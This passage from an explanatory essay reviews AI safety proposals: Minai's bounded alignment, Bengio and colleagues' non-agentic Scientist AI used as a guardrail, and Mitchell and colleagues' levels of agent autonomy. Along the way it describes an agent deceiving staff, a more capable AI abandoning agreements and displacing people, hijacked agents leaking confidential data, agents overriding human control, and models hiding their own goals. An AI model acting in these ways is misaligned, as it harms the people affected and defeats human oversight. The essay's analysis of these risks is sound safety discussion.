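Minai agrees that nobody can make a general intelligence perfectly safe, but for a different reason. He distinguishes safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, from performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning. A robot in a nursing home would need the performance attributes to deal with unforeseen situations. But an agent that can invent a plan for calming a frightened patient can also invent one for deceiving the staff, so builders have to trade some safety for usefulness.

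Minai recommends bounded alignment, in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily ideal. This is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. He would make AGI more like an animal in its drives and ways of processing information, so that it and people could understand each other. He would also teach it ethics in stages from the start of its training. Current developers usually train a model on enormous amounts of text first and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

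Some useful agents probably don't need all of the performance attributes. Minai includes among these the motivation to pursue internally generated goals, and says that even a robot waiter would need it. A robot waiter has to form subgoals, such as fetching a cloth when someone spills a drink, but it doesn't need to choose its own final goals. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that AI can be creative while people choose the problem. Some of the trade-off may come from treating subgoals and final goals as the same thing.

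A more serious problem is that "almost always" may not be good enough. Minai expects there to be millions or even billions of independent agents. If a million of them each made 1,000 decisions a day and 99.999 per cent were acceptable, they would still make 10,000 unacceptable decisions a day. We can live with other people's lapses partly because one person can usually do only limited damage and others can intervene. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that agreements between people and AI tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that a much more capable AI might have no reason to keep one. They compare such an AI to an invasive species that takes over the niche of a native one. Minai concedes that people might be no more able to constrain such agents than chimpanzees are to constrain us.

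### Intelligence without agency

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building systems that understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If asked why the bumblebees die in August, it might give a probability of 0.6 to heat and 0.3 to a parasite. It would not try to save the bees or make its prediction come true.

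Several features of the design are meant to keep it that way. Its training would reward accurate explanations and wouldn't depend on how its answers affect the world. People could also ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. Otherwise, a forecast that one candidate will win an election might help that candidate win.

Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for research and as a guardrail for other AI. Before the greenhouse robot sprayed anything, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the spraying if the risk was too high. They also think its predictions could be used to design experiments. It might therefore identify which question about the bees would be most informative, which is a large part of choosing a problem. People would still decide whether the bees were worth studying.

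The proposal's weakness is that someone could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A grower could ask it how to increase the harvest, follow its answer, report the result and ask again. If a simple program did the asking and carried out the answers, the combined system would pursue a goal even though the Scientist AI itself had none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical safeguards, security and laws to prevent it. But developers have already turned language models, which began as text predictors, into agents by connecting them to tools, and the commercial pressure to do something similar again would be strong. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues think a formal definition of right and wrong behaviour is probably impossible.

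### Refusing to build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should not give AI agents the highest level of autonomy. It reviews descriptions of AI agents and sorts the agents by how much control the user and the developer give up.

| Level | What the model controls | A greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
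| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's sequence of steps | Summarises the day's temperatures |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | Chooses whether to start the watering routine |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and how | Picks a pump and decides how long to run it |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Inspects and sprays until the whitefly are gone |
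| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes and runs a new program for the vents |

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people grow as a system gains control. A factual error in a summary may only mislead a reader, but the same error in a multi-step agent can affect every later step. An outsider who hijacks an agent can make it reveal confidential information. At the highest level of autonomy, a system that can write and run code without limits could override human control. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, although they recognise that more autonomous agents can be more helpful.

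Their "fully autonomous" agent doesn't have full autonomy in Totschnig's sense. In their example of the highest level, the system writes code in response to a user's request. A ban on that level could therefore rule out a coding assistant that does only what people ask, while permitting a multi-step agent that had acquired a final goal of its own. Since they object specifically to code that goes beyond predefined constraints, developers might comply by confining the assistant to a secure environment. That would limit the damage the assistant could do but wouldn't change what it was trying to achieve.

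A ban on systems that choose their own final goals would address that concern more directly but be much harder to enforce. An inspector can check whether a program can write and run code, but the experiments on agents without a task show that nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model has a goal of its own or is playing a character.
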